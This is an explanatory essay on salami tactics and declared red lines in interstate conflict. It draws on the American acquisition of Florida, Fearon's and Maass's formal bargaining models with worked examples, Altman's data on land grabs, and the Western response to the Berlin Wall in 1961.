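# Salami tactics and the crossing of declared thresholds in small steps

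## What salami tactics and declared thresholds are

Salami tactics are a way of taking something from a rival in pieces, each too small for the rival to go to war over. The term is used mostly in the study of international conflict, where the thing taken is usually territory or control over a stretch of sea or air, and the rival has often announced in advance a limit it will defend.

The American acquisition of Florida is a clear example of salami tactics. In 1810 Florida was Spanish and stretched west along the Gulf coast as far as the Mississippi. That September local rebels encouraged by an agent of President James Madison seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison annexed the district around it. Mobile surrendered to the Americans without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had entered Florida to fight the Seminoles, took every remaining Spanish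 fort except St. Augustine, and the next year Spain agreed to cede all of Florida. Spain resisted for years but never went to war. Its empire in the Americas was breaking up, and it would have lost far more in a war with the United States than any one fort was worth. The political scientist Richard Maass describes these events in detail in *Salami Tactics* and regards them as a textbook case.

### Deterrence and the declared threshold

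Deterrence means trying to stop someone from acting by convincing them that the consequences will outweigh the gain. A state can try to deter attacks on itself (direct deterrence) or on somebody else (extended deterrence). Deterrence can respond to an urgent threat (immediate) or be a standing policy to keep such threats from arising (general). According to *Crossing the Red Line*, a red line can accompany any of the four combinations.

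A red line, or declared threshold, is a limit that a state has announced, with a stated or implied response if someone crosses it. Scholars agree on little beyond that. A Stanford student thesis, *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, proposes four components: the situation that counts as crossing, a demand, a threat, and a justification for the threat. It suggests that a line's strength depends heavily on having all four. Many real lines lack at least one. When Barack Obama spoke of a red line on Syria's chemical weapons in August 2012, he said that crossing it would change his calculus but did not say what he would do.

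### The fait accompli

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, uses a robbery to separate three ways of getting what one wants. An armed man can shoot a stranger and take his wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot and wait for the stranger to hand the wallet over, which is coercion. Or he can snatch it and bet that the owner will not attack him to get it back. The snatch is a fait accompli, a limited gain made without the other side's permission in the hope that the other side will give way. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as an example of brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938 as coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli. Unlike the man who makes threats, the snatcher does not need anyone to believe him until he wants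 to keep the wallet.

Before the act, the challenger (the side that wants a change) would have to start any fight, but afterwards the defender would. As Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing put it in a passage that Maass quotes, "The former defender is now the potential challenger." If the challenger has built something or moved troops in, the defender may be unable to undo the change without a direct military confrontation. A warning not to enter a place deters as long as nobody is there. Once the challenger has moved in, the same warning amounts to a demand to leave, so the defender must now compel rather than deter.

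Van Jackson, who has worked as a strategist at the Pentagon, argues in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016) that a defender whose only response is violence must either keep risking war over stakes that do not justify it or show restraint and leave the initiative to the other side. He treats salami tactics as the gradual kind of fait accompli and points out that a fait accompli can also be a single act, as when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956. The nationalization was not an attempt to wear down a red line, and it led to an Israeli invasion that Nasser probably did not intend.

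### From Rákosi to Schelling

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, when it described domestic politics. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, claimed that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to disown successively larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." Each cut left fewer people to resist the next.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped American thinking about deterrence, applied the idea to the Cold War. He described an intruder who begins on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and then increases it "by imperceptible degrees", so that no single moment calls for the response the defender has promised. One of his examples was a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim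 out of sight.

Maass, who complains that scholars have mostly used the term on a you-know-it-when-you-see-it basis, gives it four features.

- **Rivalry.** The two sides compete over time in the same arena, and each treats the other's gain as its own loss. This is meant to exclude isolated episodes, among which Maass counts China's recovery of Hong Kong and, more debatably, Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh.
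- **A fait accompli.** The challenger changes the situation on purpose and without consent. The change can be as modest as a longer patrol route.
- **Limited scope.** The challenger keeps each step below what it expects to bring major retaliation, so that the defender resents the loss and still finds it too small to reverse. Maass works out when a defender will accept such a loss with a formal model.
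- **The prospect of repetition.** More steps may follow, whether or not anyone has planned them.

What counts as limited scope depends on the defender. Crimea has about two million people, yet Russia took it in 2014 without setting off a war with NATO. The challenger also has to guess where the limit is. The last feature has an odd consequence, which Maass accepts. Because salami tactics are a policy and not an outcome, a challenger whose first attempt fails, and who never tries again, may still have been using them. Applying the label to a single seizure therefore requires some evidence of what the challenger hoped to do next.

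### How often states take land this way

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) quotes totals from Altman's 2017 journal article. Between 1918 and 2016, states took territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to cede any. Maass relies on the same research when he says a fait accompli is about nine times as likely as a coercive threat to win a state land.

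The ratio depends on how Altman codes cases. He defines a land grab as an attempt to take a small part of another state. He classes attempts to conquer a whole state, such as Kuwait, as brute force and leaves them out of the comparison. In 28 of the 112 cases, the victim was immediately trying to retake what it had just lost, and Altman counted each attempt as a separate land grab. Without these retaking attempts, 84 cases remain and the ratio falls from nearly nine to one to about six and a half to one.

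The count is 30 land grabs and 11 coerced cessions before 1945, and 82 land grabs and two coerced cessions from 1945 onward. Land grabs ran at slightly more than one a year in both periods, while coerced cessions nearly disappeared. Since the world has many more states than it had in the 1930s, land grabs per state have probably become rarer. The National Interest took these counts to mean that faits accomplis are on the rise, which the yearly rates do not seem to support.

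These figures describe how land changed hands, but they do not give the odds that a seizure will succeed. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 was a fait accompli, and Britain took the islands back by force within months. Counting only public threats also misses cases where a government gave up territory after a private warning, so the figures may understate coercion. Salami tactics require a series of seizures, and a table that lists each seizure separately cannot show how many were part of a series.

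The data are more direct on the risk of war. Altman's 2018 slides list 36 seizures of islands since 1918 (28 without repeats). Only the Falklands seizure led to war, but seizing islands may be less likely to do so than seizing other territory. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, the data now cover 175 conquest attempts of all kinds up to 2024, and miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars after 1945.

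Brandon Colas, an American army officer, draws on Altman's research in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022) and reports that most faits accomplis since 1990 have taken place where there was no garrison. He says this may be because troops deter challengers or because states don't garrison the places they care least about.

### Weak points in a red line

In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argues that challengers who mostly want to avoid war will look for places where a red line is unclear. He treats the weaknesses that invite a fait accompli as essentially types of gray area. He could count the geographical ones, which are islands that lie between two countries' core territories and stretches of border whose course is ambiguous. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 aimed at one or the other. Territorial disputes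 cluster in such places anyway, so this proportion alone proves little. Altman's finding that gray areas make a seizure more effective at gaining ground without provoking war is stronger evidence.

A declared line can also leave gaps that are not geographic. Obama's 2012 remark referred to "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used, which set no clear amount. A line may also leave unclear whose actions count as crossing it. Maass notes that a challenger can claim that a patrol strayed by mistake or that private citizens seized a place on their own. Madison disowned the "Patriots" who took Amelia Island in 1812 while discouraging Georgia's governor from making them give it back. A line may also name only one of several acts that would serve the challenger's purpose. Altman and Miller, writing on nuclear proliferation, observe that a state could draw its line at enriching uranium,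 building a weapon or testing one, and that each choice leaves a proliferator something to exploit. A line at testing, for instance, leaves every earlier stage of the work open.

More precise wording closes some of these gaps. Altman doubts that this is enough and thinks the best tool is often a tripwire, a force placed so that crossing the line triggers a larger response.

### Three ways of slicing

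One method is to advance towards the line but stop short of it, as in much of what strategists call the gray zone. According to *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025), gray-zone acts threaten core aspects of statehood but stay below the level of armed force that has traditionally justified military self-defence, and international law has indirectly helped to create the zone. A legal threshold for self-defence protects states from wars over trifles, but a challenger can also use it to judge how far to go. Van Jackson's example is North Korea, which has used small-scale violence against the alliance between the United States and South Korea while trying to keep each incident below the level at which the allies would retaliate. The allies never have to break a promise, but their commitment comes to look "porous and infirm," in Schelling's words.

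A challenger can also cross the line itself, but by so little that the promised response looks out of proportion. Andrew Jackson's capture of Pensacola clearly violated Spanish territory, but Spain chose not to treat it as a cause for war. Defenders of the status quo also cross lines this way. Colas remarked in mid-2022 that Russia had been announcing red lines over Ukraine since February, that "we've crossed a lot of those red lines", and that Russia had not acted on them. He concluded that Russia lacked either the means or the will. That may be right, but a state with both could still let small crossings pass one at a time, so inaction is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a large one.

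The remaining method is to do something that the line does not cover. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers responded by flying in supplies, and the Soviets could have stopped the aircraft only by attacking them. The Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis are the two crises that Altman examines closely in his thesis, and he sees both as contests to take as much as possible without overtly firing on the other side.

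Schelling's example of the child shows why the three methods are hard to tell apart in practice. The parents had not said what "in the water" meant, so putting only the feet in could be a step short of the forbidden act, a small breach, or something the rule didn't cover.

### Plans, opportunities and drift

A series of small gains need not come from a plan. Maass describes two kinds of deliberate series, a campaign mapped out in advance and a more opportunistic one, in which a government with broad ambitions takes each opportunity as it appears. In both, someone in power wants the combined gains. Madison's agents had instructions to begin in West Florida and then move on to East Florida, which looks like a plan.

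Drift differs from salami tactics because small steps can add up without anyone intending the total. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states since 1945 have seized such small pieces of it. Actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and career incentives within the armed forces are often the cause. Several officers could each make a small advance to build a reputation, and the result would look like a strategy to the state across the border.

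The defender loses the same land whether an ambitious officer acted on his own or his government planned the seizure, but what is likely to happen next differs, and so does the remedy. A firm protest to the capital may be enough to rein in the officer, whereas a government carrying out a plan has presumably allowed for protests. The defender seldom knows which it faces, and the challenger has every reason to keep it guessing. After Andrew Jackson captured Spanish forts in Florida, President Monroe rebuked him strongly enough to convince Spain's negotiator that the general had acted on his own. Monroe's secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, then used the captured forts to press for the rest of Florida.

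## Why a rational defender accepts each small loss

A defender that cannot tell whether a step is planned or accidental has a reason to wait, but it might let each step pass even if it knew the whole plan in advance. The political scientist James Fearon shows why in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using a mathematical model in which neither side has secrets and the defender can see exactly where the concessions lead.

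### A game of repeated land grabs

In the model, two states share a territory, with the challenger holding a share x and the defender holding 1 − x. In each round the challenger chooses a new division, which Fearon suggests picturing as a military grab that presents the defender with a fait accompli. The defender either accepts the new division or goes to war. A war ends with one state owning everything and the other eliminated.

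The challenger's chance of winning a war, p(x), depends on the land it held before its latest grab, because it has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. Accepting the grab gives the challenger that time. So as long as the challenger keeps gaining, the defender will never have better odds than it has today.

Fearon measures the defender's cost of war, c₂, on a scale where holding the whole territory for one round is worth 1. Both states discount each later round by a factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, holding land next round is worth 90 percent as much as holding it now, and holding it the round after that is worth 81 percent as much. Holding the whole territory for ever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

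Suppose the challenger moves its share from x to y. The defender accepts if

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c₂ ≤ (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c₂]

The left side is the defender's expected value from fighting now, which is its chance of winning times the value of owning everything forever, minus the cost of the war. The right side is the value of one round of peace with a slightly smaller share, plus the discounted value of fighting in the next round at slightly worse odds. The defender will not fight in the next round either, but the challenger will again take as much as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the defender no better off than fighting would, so the value of fighting in the next round can be used as the value of the rest of the game.

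If p(x) is continuous, a tiny change in land cannot cause a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. Fearon proves that the challenger can then always propose a division that the defender is just willing to accept, and that the challenger prefers this to demanding more and getting a war. War therefore never happens, and land changes hands through a series of small concessions unless the two sides have already reached a stable division.

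The simplest case is p(x) = x, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. If the defender also values every bit of land equally, the challenger takes a slice of c₂(1 − δ)² in each round. With c₂ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the slice is 0.005, or half a percent of the territory.

Starting from an even split, a war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the defender. If the challenger raises its share to 0.505 and the defender accepts, the defender gets 0.495 this round and could fight a war worth 4.45 in the next. Accepting is therefore worth 0.495 + 0.9 × 4.45 = 4.5, the same as fighting now. If the challenger took 0.51 instead, accepting would be worth only 4.45, so the defender would fight.

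At this rate the challenger needs 100 rounds to get from an even split to the whole territory, though the end would probably come a little sooner. Once the defender holds less than a twentieth of the land, the damage from a war would outweigh what it could expect to win, so it would have no reason to refuse even a demand for all the rest. Fearon remarks that at some point a weak state prefers to "go out of business" quietly. How many years this takes depends on how fast the challenger can turn new land into military strength. If that takes a year each round, the defender would survive for most of a century.

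If the defender announced that it would fight over any slice, however thin, it would be bluffing, since it would be better off giving up any slice thinner than 0.005. Fearon concludes that no state can credibly threaten war over a thin enough slice.

The defender gains nothing from the peace, though. It gets 4.5 whether it fights or gives way, because the challenger makes all the demands and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works through a single-round game in which the satisfied state makes the offer instead. There the satisfied state keeps the saving, so it prefers conceding to fighting no matter how much it has to concede.

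Slices get larger as the cost of war rises, and doubling c₂ doubles their size. Greater patience makes them smaller. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, each slice shrinks to 0.00005 and the same loss takes 10,000 rounds.

A defender resists harder when its rival will use the lost land against it later. Fearon compares the case above with one in which land has no effect on the odds of winning a war. There the challenger takes c₂(1 − δ), or 0.05, at once and then stops, because the defender is as strong as before and would fight over any more. When land does affect the odds, the defender gives up only a tenth as much in the first round, but after ten rounds it has lost the same amount and continues to lose more.

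### Where the slicing stops

The slices in this example stay the same size because each 1% of the land lost lowers the defender's chance of winning a war by one percentage point. The link between land and strength could be weaker or stronger. Fearon writes the general straight-line case as p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, where the slope b is how much the chance of winning changes with the share of land held. He calls a slope below 1 defence dominance and a slope above 1 offence dominance. Other scholars use these terms more loosely, for how hard or easy it is to attack and take ground.

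Suppose b is 0.5, with the same cost of war and the same patience. An even split still gives even odds, but a challenger with 60 percent of the land now has only a 55 percent chance of winning. The concessions lead towards a division of

x* = ½ + c₂(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

which is 0.6. There the defender holds 0.4 of the land, worth 4 if it keeps it for ever, and a war is also worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.5 = 4. If the challenger went to 0.61 and stayed there, peace would be worth 3.9, while fighting at once would still be worth 4. The defender would fight, and the challenger knows it. The defender has lost land faster than it has lost strength, so a threat that would have been a bluff at the start is now believable. A challenger that began with more than 0.6 would even have to give some land back.

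When b is 1.5, each slice is larger than the last. The first is smaller than in the simple case because the defender can see how much each loss will hurt. But each loss weakens the defender so much that the challenger can take more the next time. Fearon points out that one might have expected heavier consequences to make both sides stand firm and freeze the border. A challenger that started with less than 0.4 of the land would instead give some up, even though it makes all the offers.

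| Slope b | First slice from an even split | Later slices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defence dominance) | about 0.009 | each about 9 percent smaller | challenger's share levels off at 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.005 | all the same size | defender loses everything in about 100 rounds |
| 1.5 (offence dominance) | about 0.003 | each about 3 percent larger | defender loses everything in a little over 40 rounds |

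Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons create defence dominance between the major powers. If they are right, slicing between those powers should stop early. But nuclear weapons also raise the cost of war, and a higher c₂ moves the stopping point further from an even split. In the example with b = 0.5, a war five times as costly would move x* from 0.6 to 1, so the challenger would take everything. It is hard to say which effect is larger without putting numbers on both.

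Fearon also checks how much his results depend on letting one side make all the offers. He allows any procedure in which either side can fight in any round, and looks at peaceful outcomes in which land moves in only one direction. If the costs of war are low enough or the states are patient enough, the pattern still holds. Under defence dominance the states end up near an even split unless they start very far from one, while under offence dominance a clearly weaker state loses all or nearly all of its land. In the simple case p(x) = x, however, neither state would ever rather fight than keep its current share for ever, and the result depends on who makes the offers. The 100-round elimination is therefore less general than the other two results, and a defender that could take slices of its own might do much better.

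### How slicing can still lead to war

Peace in Fearon's model depends on the odds of winning a war changing smoothly as land changes hands. Suppose a river divides the two states, and whoever loses its own bank can no longer defend the rest of its land. Giving up a small strip would then suddenly lower the defender's odds, so it may prefer to fight before giving it up. Both sides would be better off if the challenger could bind itself not to exploit its new position, but it has no way to do so. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. He adds that leaders may wrongly expect such a drop if they think they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed with any less. War can also break out if the land cannot be divided into small enough pieces.

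Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause the breakdown in this model and in several other models of war. Small steps therefore have a further advantage for a challenger, because they keep each shift in power small. *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013), a short post on the political science site Good Authority, applies this reasoning to China's air defence zone. The United States told its commercial airlines to inform the Chinese authorities of their flight plans, which the post describes as a small step. It argues that occupying islands would be a large step, and that China would have to take such a step at some point if it wanted to dominate the region. This assumes that China could not divide an occupation into smaller steps.

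Fearon also gives both states the same discount factor. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that war can occur if one state cares more about the future than the other and the odds of winning change steeply with the land each holds. A declining state that cares about the future wants a large concession now to make up for its later weakness, and a rising state that cares mostly about the present will not give it one. Chadefaux admits that this is hard to test, since how much a government values the future is difficult to observe.

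He also describes a solution. States can bargain directly over the sources of power, as when the United States scrapped battleships it was still building under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A challenger that really wanted only one slice could prove it the same way, for instance by pulling its troops back from the new border.

The least realistic assumption seems to be that the defender sees exactly how much the challenger has taken. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) instead gives the defender a noisy signal, such as an installation on a disputed island that might be civilian or military. If the defender accepted whatever it saw, the challenger would take more and blame the noise. The defender therefore has to refuse some of the time, so conflict occurs even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. In a single-round version with a prize worth 1 and normally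 distributed errors, the two sides agree 70 percent of the time when the error variance is 0.5 and 38 percent when it is 1.

In Wolitzky's version of salami tactics, the game never ends, and neither does a conflict once it begins. The chance that conflict has broken out then approaches certainty as the rounds pass, which is nearly the opposite of Fearon's permanent peace. The difference may matter less than it appears to, because patient players can delay conflict for a very long time if the signal is informative enough and both players see it. Under those conditions, the defender can also hold the challenger to a modest share by threatening permanent conflict after a bad enough signal. This threat mostly fails if only the defender sees the signal.

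### Retaliation short of war

In Fearon's model, the defender can only accept the loss or go to war. Real governments can also impose sanctions, expel diplomats or seize something elsewhere, and Maass built the model in *Salami Tactics* partly to allow for such responses. The defender in his model is also unsure what the challenger will do next.

The challenger spends c to gain influence i. The defender then either accepts the loss or spends r on retaliation, which has a probability v of reversing it. The defender also fears further losses worth f, so it should accept the first loss when r > v(i + f). If an outpost is worth 1 to the defender and the later losses it fears are worth 4, it would spend up to 4 on retaliation with an 80 percent chance of working, but no more than 0.5 if the chance were 10 percent.

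From this Maass derives five conditions that favour salami tactics:

- retaliation would cost the defender a lot
- the defender would probably fail to reverse the step
- the step costs the challenger little
- the defender does not much fear further steps
- the challenger expects further gains.

The size of the slice is not on the list because a bigger slice is worth more to the challenger, but the defender is also more likely to fight for it.

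All five conditions held in Florida. Spain was in no state to fight, since it faced revolts in the rest of its American empire and had come out of a civil war only in 1813. It hoped for help from the European powers, but they did not invite the Spanish king when they met at Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818, and Britain's foreign secretary persuaded them to refuse Spain military aid. Two months later Adams startled the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics.

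Spain also had little chance of reversing the American gains. After Jackson's campaign it held only one outpost, and Adams warned that without an early settlement Spain "would not have the possession of Florida to give us."

The Americans had needed little force to get this far. In 1810 Madison sent one man, William Wykoff, to encourage revolt in West Florida. The "Patriots" who took Amelia Island in 1812 were 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Jackson had more than 1,000 men in 1818, but the garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight.

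American presidents also tried to calm Spain's fears about what would come next. They justified their advances as self-defence against pirates and raiders, and from 1816 they offered a fixed boundary with Spanish Mexico. The boundary became Spain's main demand, and Monroe and Adams agreed to it in 1819 knowing that the United States would probably break it eventually. In the treaty, the United States gave up any claim to Texas. Six years later Adams instructed his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the border further into Mexican territory.

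Maass chose the Florida case because it closely fitted the conditions his model assumes, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it. He leaves for later work the cases in which states did not use salami tactics. Those cases would show whether the five conditions distinguish states that use the tactics from states that don't.

The model also covers a challenger that expects punishment but goes ahead anyway. This makes sense when the gain is large and the defender is unlikely to reverse it. In Maass's example, Crimea, Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions in 2014, but he wanted to secure the naval base at Sevastopol and stop Ukraine from joining NATO. His approval rating also rose by about 20 points, to over 80 percent. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Putin had probably expected them to cost less, because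 oil still sold for around $100 a barrel into August 2014 and the later fall in its price made the damage worse.

The model does less to explain why anyone would impose those sanctions. In Maass's equations, punishment hurts the challenger but benefits the defender only if the punishment reverses the original step. By that logic, a government that saw no chance of recovering Crimea should have done nothing, even if the sanctions cost it little. Maass leaves out the possibility that sanctions could discourage the next seizure without recovering Crimea, which is surely part of the reason for imposing them.

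Every quantity in the model, including the defender's fear of further losses, is the challenger's estimate. Maass accepts that a challenger who misjudges what the defender values may provoke an unexpected reaction. Argentina's government seems to have made this mistake over the Falklands.

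## When the only responses are too large: the Berlin Wall, 1961

In Maass's account, the defender can retaliate without going to war, but a real government can do that only if it has a response of about the right size. Military responses tend to be large. An army can retake a province, but it has no obvious way to answer a rival who moves a fence by ten metres. A response is lumpy when even its smallest useful version would hurt the defender more than losing one slice would.

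### Ten slices and one expensive response

Suppose a challenger can take something in ten slices, each worth 1 to the defender, and the defender would lose 5 by making its smallest useful response. If the defender weighs each slice separately, it never responds, because it would lose 5 to save 1, and it ends up losing 10 in total to avoid losing 5.

The answer changes if the defender counts the slices still to come. Suppose one response would stop the current slice and every later one. By responding to the first slice, the defender then saves 10 and loses 5. Responding to the fifth saves 6, responding to the sixth breaks even, and from the seventh onwards the defender loses more than it saves by responding. A defender that waits until it is certain what the challenger wants can therefore respond too late. The odds of success matter, as they do in Maass's model. With an even chance of ending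 the series, the defender only breaks even at the first slice.

A smaller response helps too. If the defender loses 0.8 by undoing a slice worth 1, it can undo each slice as it comes. It would lose 8 by undoing all ten, which is more than it would lose with the single large response, so undoing slices one by one is better mainly if the large response might fail or the challenger might give up early. The challenger can also cut thinner slices. If it cuts twenty slices worth 0.5 each, a response that loses the defender 0.8 is again too large, so the defender needs responses that it can shrink as the slices shrink.

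The challenger may be unable to divide the stake into small pieces. If the smallest piece it can take is worth 6, even a defender that ignores the future has a reason to spend 5 at once to protect it.

### When the smallest piece is too big

In Fearon's model, the defender anticipates future losses and still gives way, because the challenger can make each demand small enough that the defender prefers conceding to fighting. In the same paper, Fearon considers territory that comes in fixed units, which limits how small a demand can be. In his simplest case, with an even split, a war cost of 0.5 for the defender and a discount factor of 0.9, the defender will give up at most half a percent of the territory in a round. If the smallest unit is one percent, the defender would rather fight than give one up. The challenger would rather keep its half than fight, so it demands nothing and the border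 stays where it is.

Smaller units don't help the challenger much if the defender is patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, the defender would refuse to give up even one part in ten thousand. Fearon shows that this holds for any unit, however small, as long as the defender cares enough about the future. Losing a fixed piece of land weakens the defender by a definite amount, and a patient defender counts the consequences over a very long time.

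Whether this refusal leads to war depends on the challenger. Fearon calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight now than live with the present border forever. Suppose land matters a great deal to military strength (a slope of 1.5), the challenger holds 65 percent of it, and a war would cost each side 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 again. The challenger has a 72.5 percent chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 6.75 to it, compared with 6.5 for keeping its present share. It is therefore dissatisfied and will demand more. For the defender, fighting is worth 2.25 and giving up one percent is worth 2.23, so it fights. In general, Fearon finds that fixed units produce war when the balance of power is moderately uneven, but the border stays where it is when the balance is roughly even or extremely uneven.

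He suggests that nationalism can make land indivisible if a government gains nothing from holding only part of a region, and he gives the example of an island that two states have no practical way to share. He concedes that assuming no compromise was available does little to "explain" a war, but in his result a very slight indivisibility is enough. A patient defender facing a contented challenger is therefore better off with a stake that is hard to divide.

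### Hassling as a smaller response

In 2016 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that "our traditional approach is either we're at peace or at conflict." He thought this was inadequate against rivals who advance their interests while avoiding American strengths. Kenkel and Schram (2023) open a paper on why wars happen with his remark.

Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, uses the word "hassling" for low-level operations that slow a rival's growth without going to war. According to Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, states can use them to avoid a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A state that can hold its rival back with little effort has less reason to start a war now. Hassling therefore gives Fearon's defender a third choice, which it can use in small amounts.

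Better hassling can also leave a defender worse off. In the model in *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), Schram assumes that a rising state does not know how good the defender is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can rise before the defender hassles it or goes to war. He finds that improving the defender's ability can provoke a damaging reaction from the rising state. This could happen, for example, if having good small responses makes the defender less likely to go to war. A rising state that no longer fears war may decide to put up with the harassment and take more.

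Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, asks why both sides put up with low-level conflict that costs them money and settles nothing. He argues that the conflict might continue even after a major war, which makes winning such a war less valuable and the declining state less tempted to start one. Both authors treat hassling as a way to weaken a rival or make war less attractive, not as a way to reverse a loss. A defender that wants its fence moved back ten metres may therefore still have no way to do that.

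### What Kennedy promised to defend

On 25 July 1961 President John F. Kennedy spoke on radio and television about Berlin. The victors of the Second World War had divided the city into American, British, French and Soviet sectors, and the three western sectors lay 110 miles inside East Germany. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to end the Western powers' rights there by signing a treaty with East Germany.

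Kennedy's *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961) named three things that the United States would defend: the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it across East Germany, and the freedom of its two million people to choose their own way of life. He said an attack on the city would count as an attack on all of NATO. He also anticipated salami tactics, promising that the Communists would not drive the West out "either gradually or by force." He asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces, partly to make intermediate responses possible. "We intend to have a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action," he said.

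East Germans who wanted to leave could still travel to East Berlin and cross into the western sectors. Kennedy called West Berlin an "escape hatch for refugees" and spoke of the two and a half million people who had fled East Germany, but he did not promise to keep the border inside the city open or say what he would do if someone closed it.

### Barbed wire, then concrete

Early on 13 August East German forces put up barbed wire and other barriers around the western sectors and stopped East Germans from entering them. According to John Ausland, an American diplomat on the task force that handled Berlin, the East German leader Walter Ulbricht then watched the reactions for six days while strengthening the fence. He began building the wall itself on 19 August, and on 23 August he cut the number of crossing points from 12 to seven. Ausland's account was published in 1971 and reprinted in the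 Foreign Service Journal in 2019. He could only infer what Ulbricht was waiting for, but a strong Western reaction in those six days would have come while the barrier was still wire, which is much easier to take down than concrete.

Within hours, Secretary of State Dean Rusk issued a statement calling the closure a violation of Berlin's four-power status, which made the four occupying powers jointly responsible for the whole city. He promised a vigorous protest. The Western commandants in Berlin delivered their protest on 15 August. The city's deputy mayor, Franz Amrehn, had already complained that far smaller incidents used to bring a protest on the same day.

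### The search for a response

The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*, a State Department collection of telegrams, memoranda and minutes, documents the next two weeks in detail. On 15 August Kennedy's senior advisers discussed economic countermeasures and found each one too small or too risky. Staying away from the Leipzig trade fair was "much too trivial to count." Broader sanctions could set off a series of challenges and responses that might end with the Soviets cutting off West Berlin.

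The proposal that came closest to fitting the offence was to stop issuing the papers that East Germans needed to visit Western countries. This had worked a year earlier, when East Germany was harassing civilian traffic. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told him nobody expected it to work this time and added, "I doubt if we should take little actions in reprisal against this big one." A British diplomat pointed out that a ban with no chance of success could never be lifted without embarrassment. The British also feared that East Germany would retaliate by closing off East Berlin completely.

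Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also considered moving the American troops in West Berlin closer to the Brandenburg Gate, but the idea failed because NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, thought it might provoke the East Germans into doing more. Rusk advised against going to the United Nations because too few African and Asian governments would support the West, and a poor showing might encourage Khrushchev. The advisers agreed that the closure was "not a shooting issue" and was mainly an opportunity for propaganda.

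Washington also needed its allies, which made it harder to choose the scale of any response. The French ambassador often had no instructions. The list of British documents in *Britain and the Berlin Crisis* records Washington's disappointment that London would send only armoured vehicles to Berlin. The Western governments dropped a planned joint declaration because they could not agree on its contents. By 21 August they had settled for a boycott of the Leipzig fair and a partial ban on travel papers. They agreed to present the ban as a way to keep East German propagandists out rather than as a countermeasure.

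The American mission in Berlin argued for the opposite approach. It reported on 16 August that the Soviets had taken "such a big slice of salami" without hindrance that they would soon want more. It thought that a countermeasure equal to the violation would only punish, and that a deterrent had to be larger. Its precedent came from the previous September, when East Germany restricted travel and West Germany responded by cancelling their trade agreement. The mission believed that this had held the East Germans back for about a year. In the ten-slice example, this amounts to accepting a loss of 5 over a slice worth 1 because the other nine are also at stake. The mission admitted that the Soviets might retaliate but thought that the West should take the risk.

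### Sending a battle group

Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, wrote to Kennedy on 16 August that the closure was the most serious encroachment since the blockade of 1948. He did not expect his proposals to change the situation much, but he warned that inaction would destroy West Berliners' confidence in the Western powers. Edward R. Murrow, the former broadcaster who ran the US Information Agency, was in the city and sent the same warning. He reported that nobody there wanted violence, "merely some action".

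The next day Kennedy decided to send a battle group of 1,500 to 1,800 men to join the garrison. Norstad wrote that 12,000 or 13,000 troops in Berlin could do very little more than the 10,000 or 11,000 already there. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, noted that the reasons for sending the battle group were political and psychological. Kennedy also sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson and General Lucius Clay, whom West Berliners remembered from the blockade.

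Kennedy wrote in his reply to Brandt that only war could reverse the closure, and that neither the Americans nor their allies nor Brandt himself had ever supposed that they should go to war over it. He dismissed most of the proposed responses, including several of Brandt's, as "mere trifles compared to what has been done." The reinforcement would show that the United States rejected the Soviet demand for Western troops to leave West Berlin. Kennedy therefore used the battle group to protect what the West still had and did not try to recover what it had just lost. Maass's equations leave out this kind of purpose.

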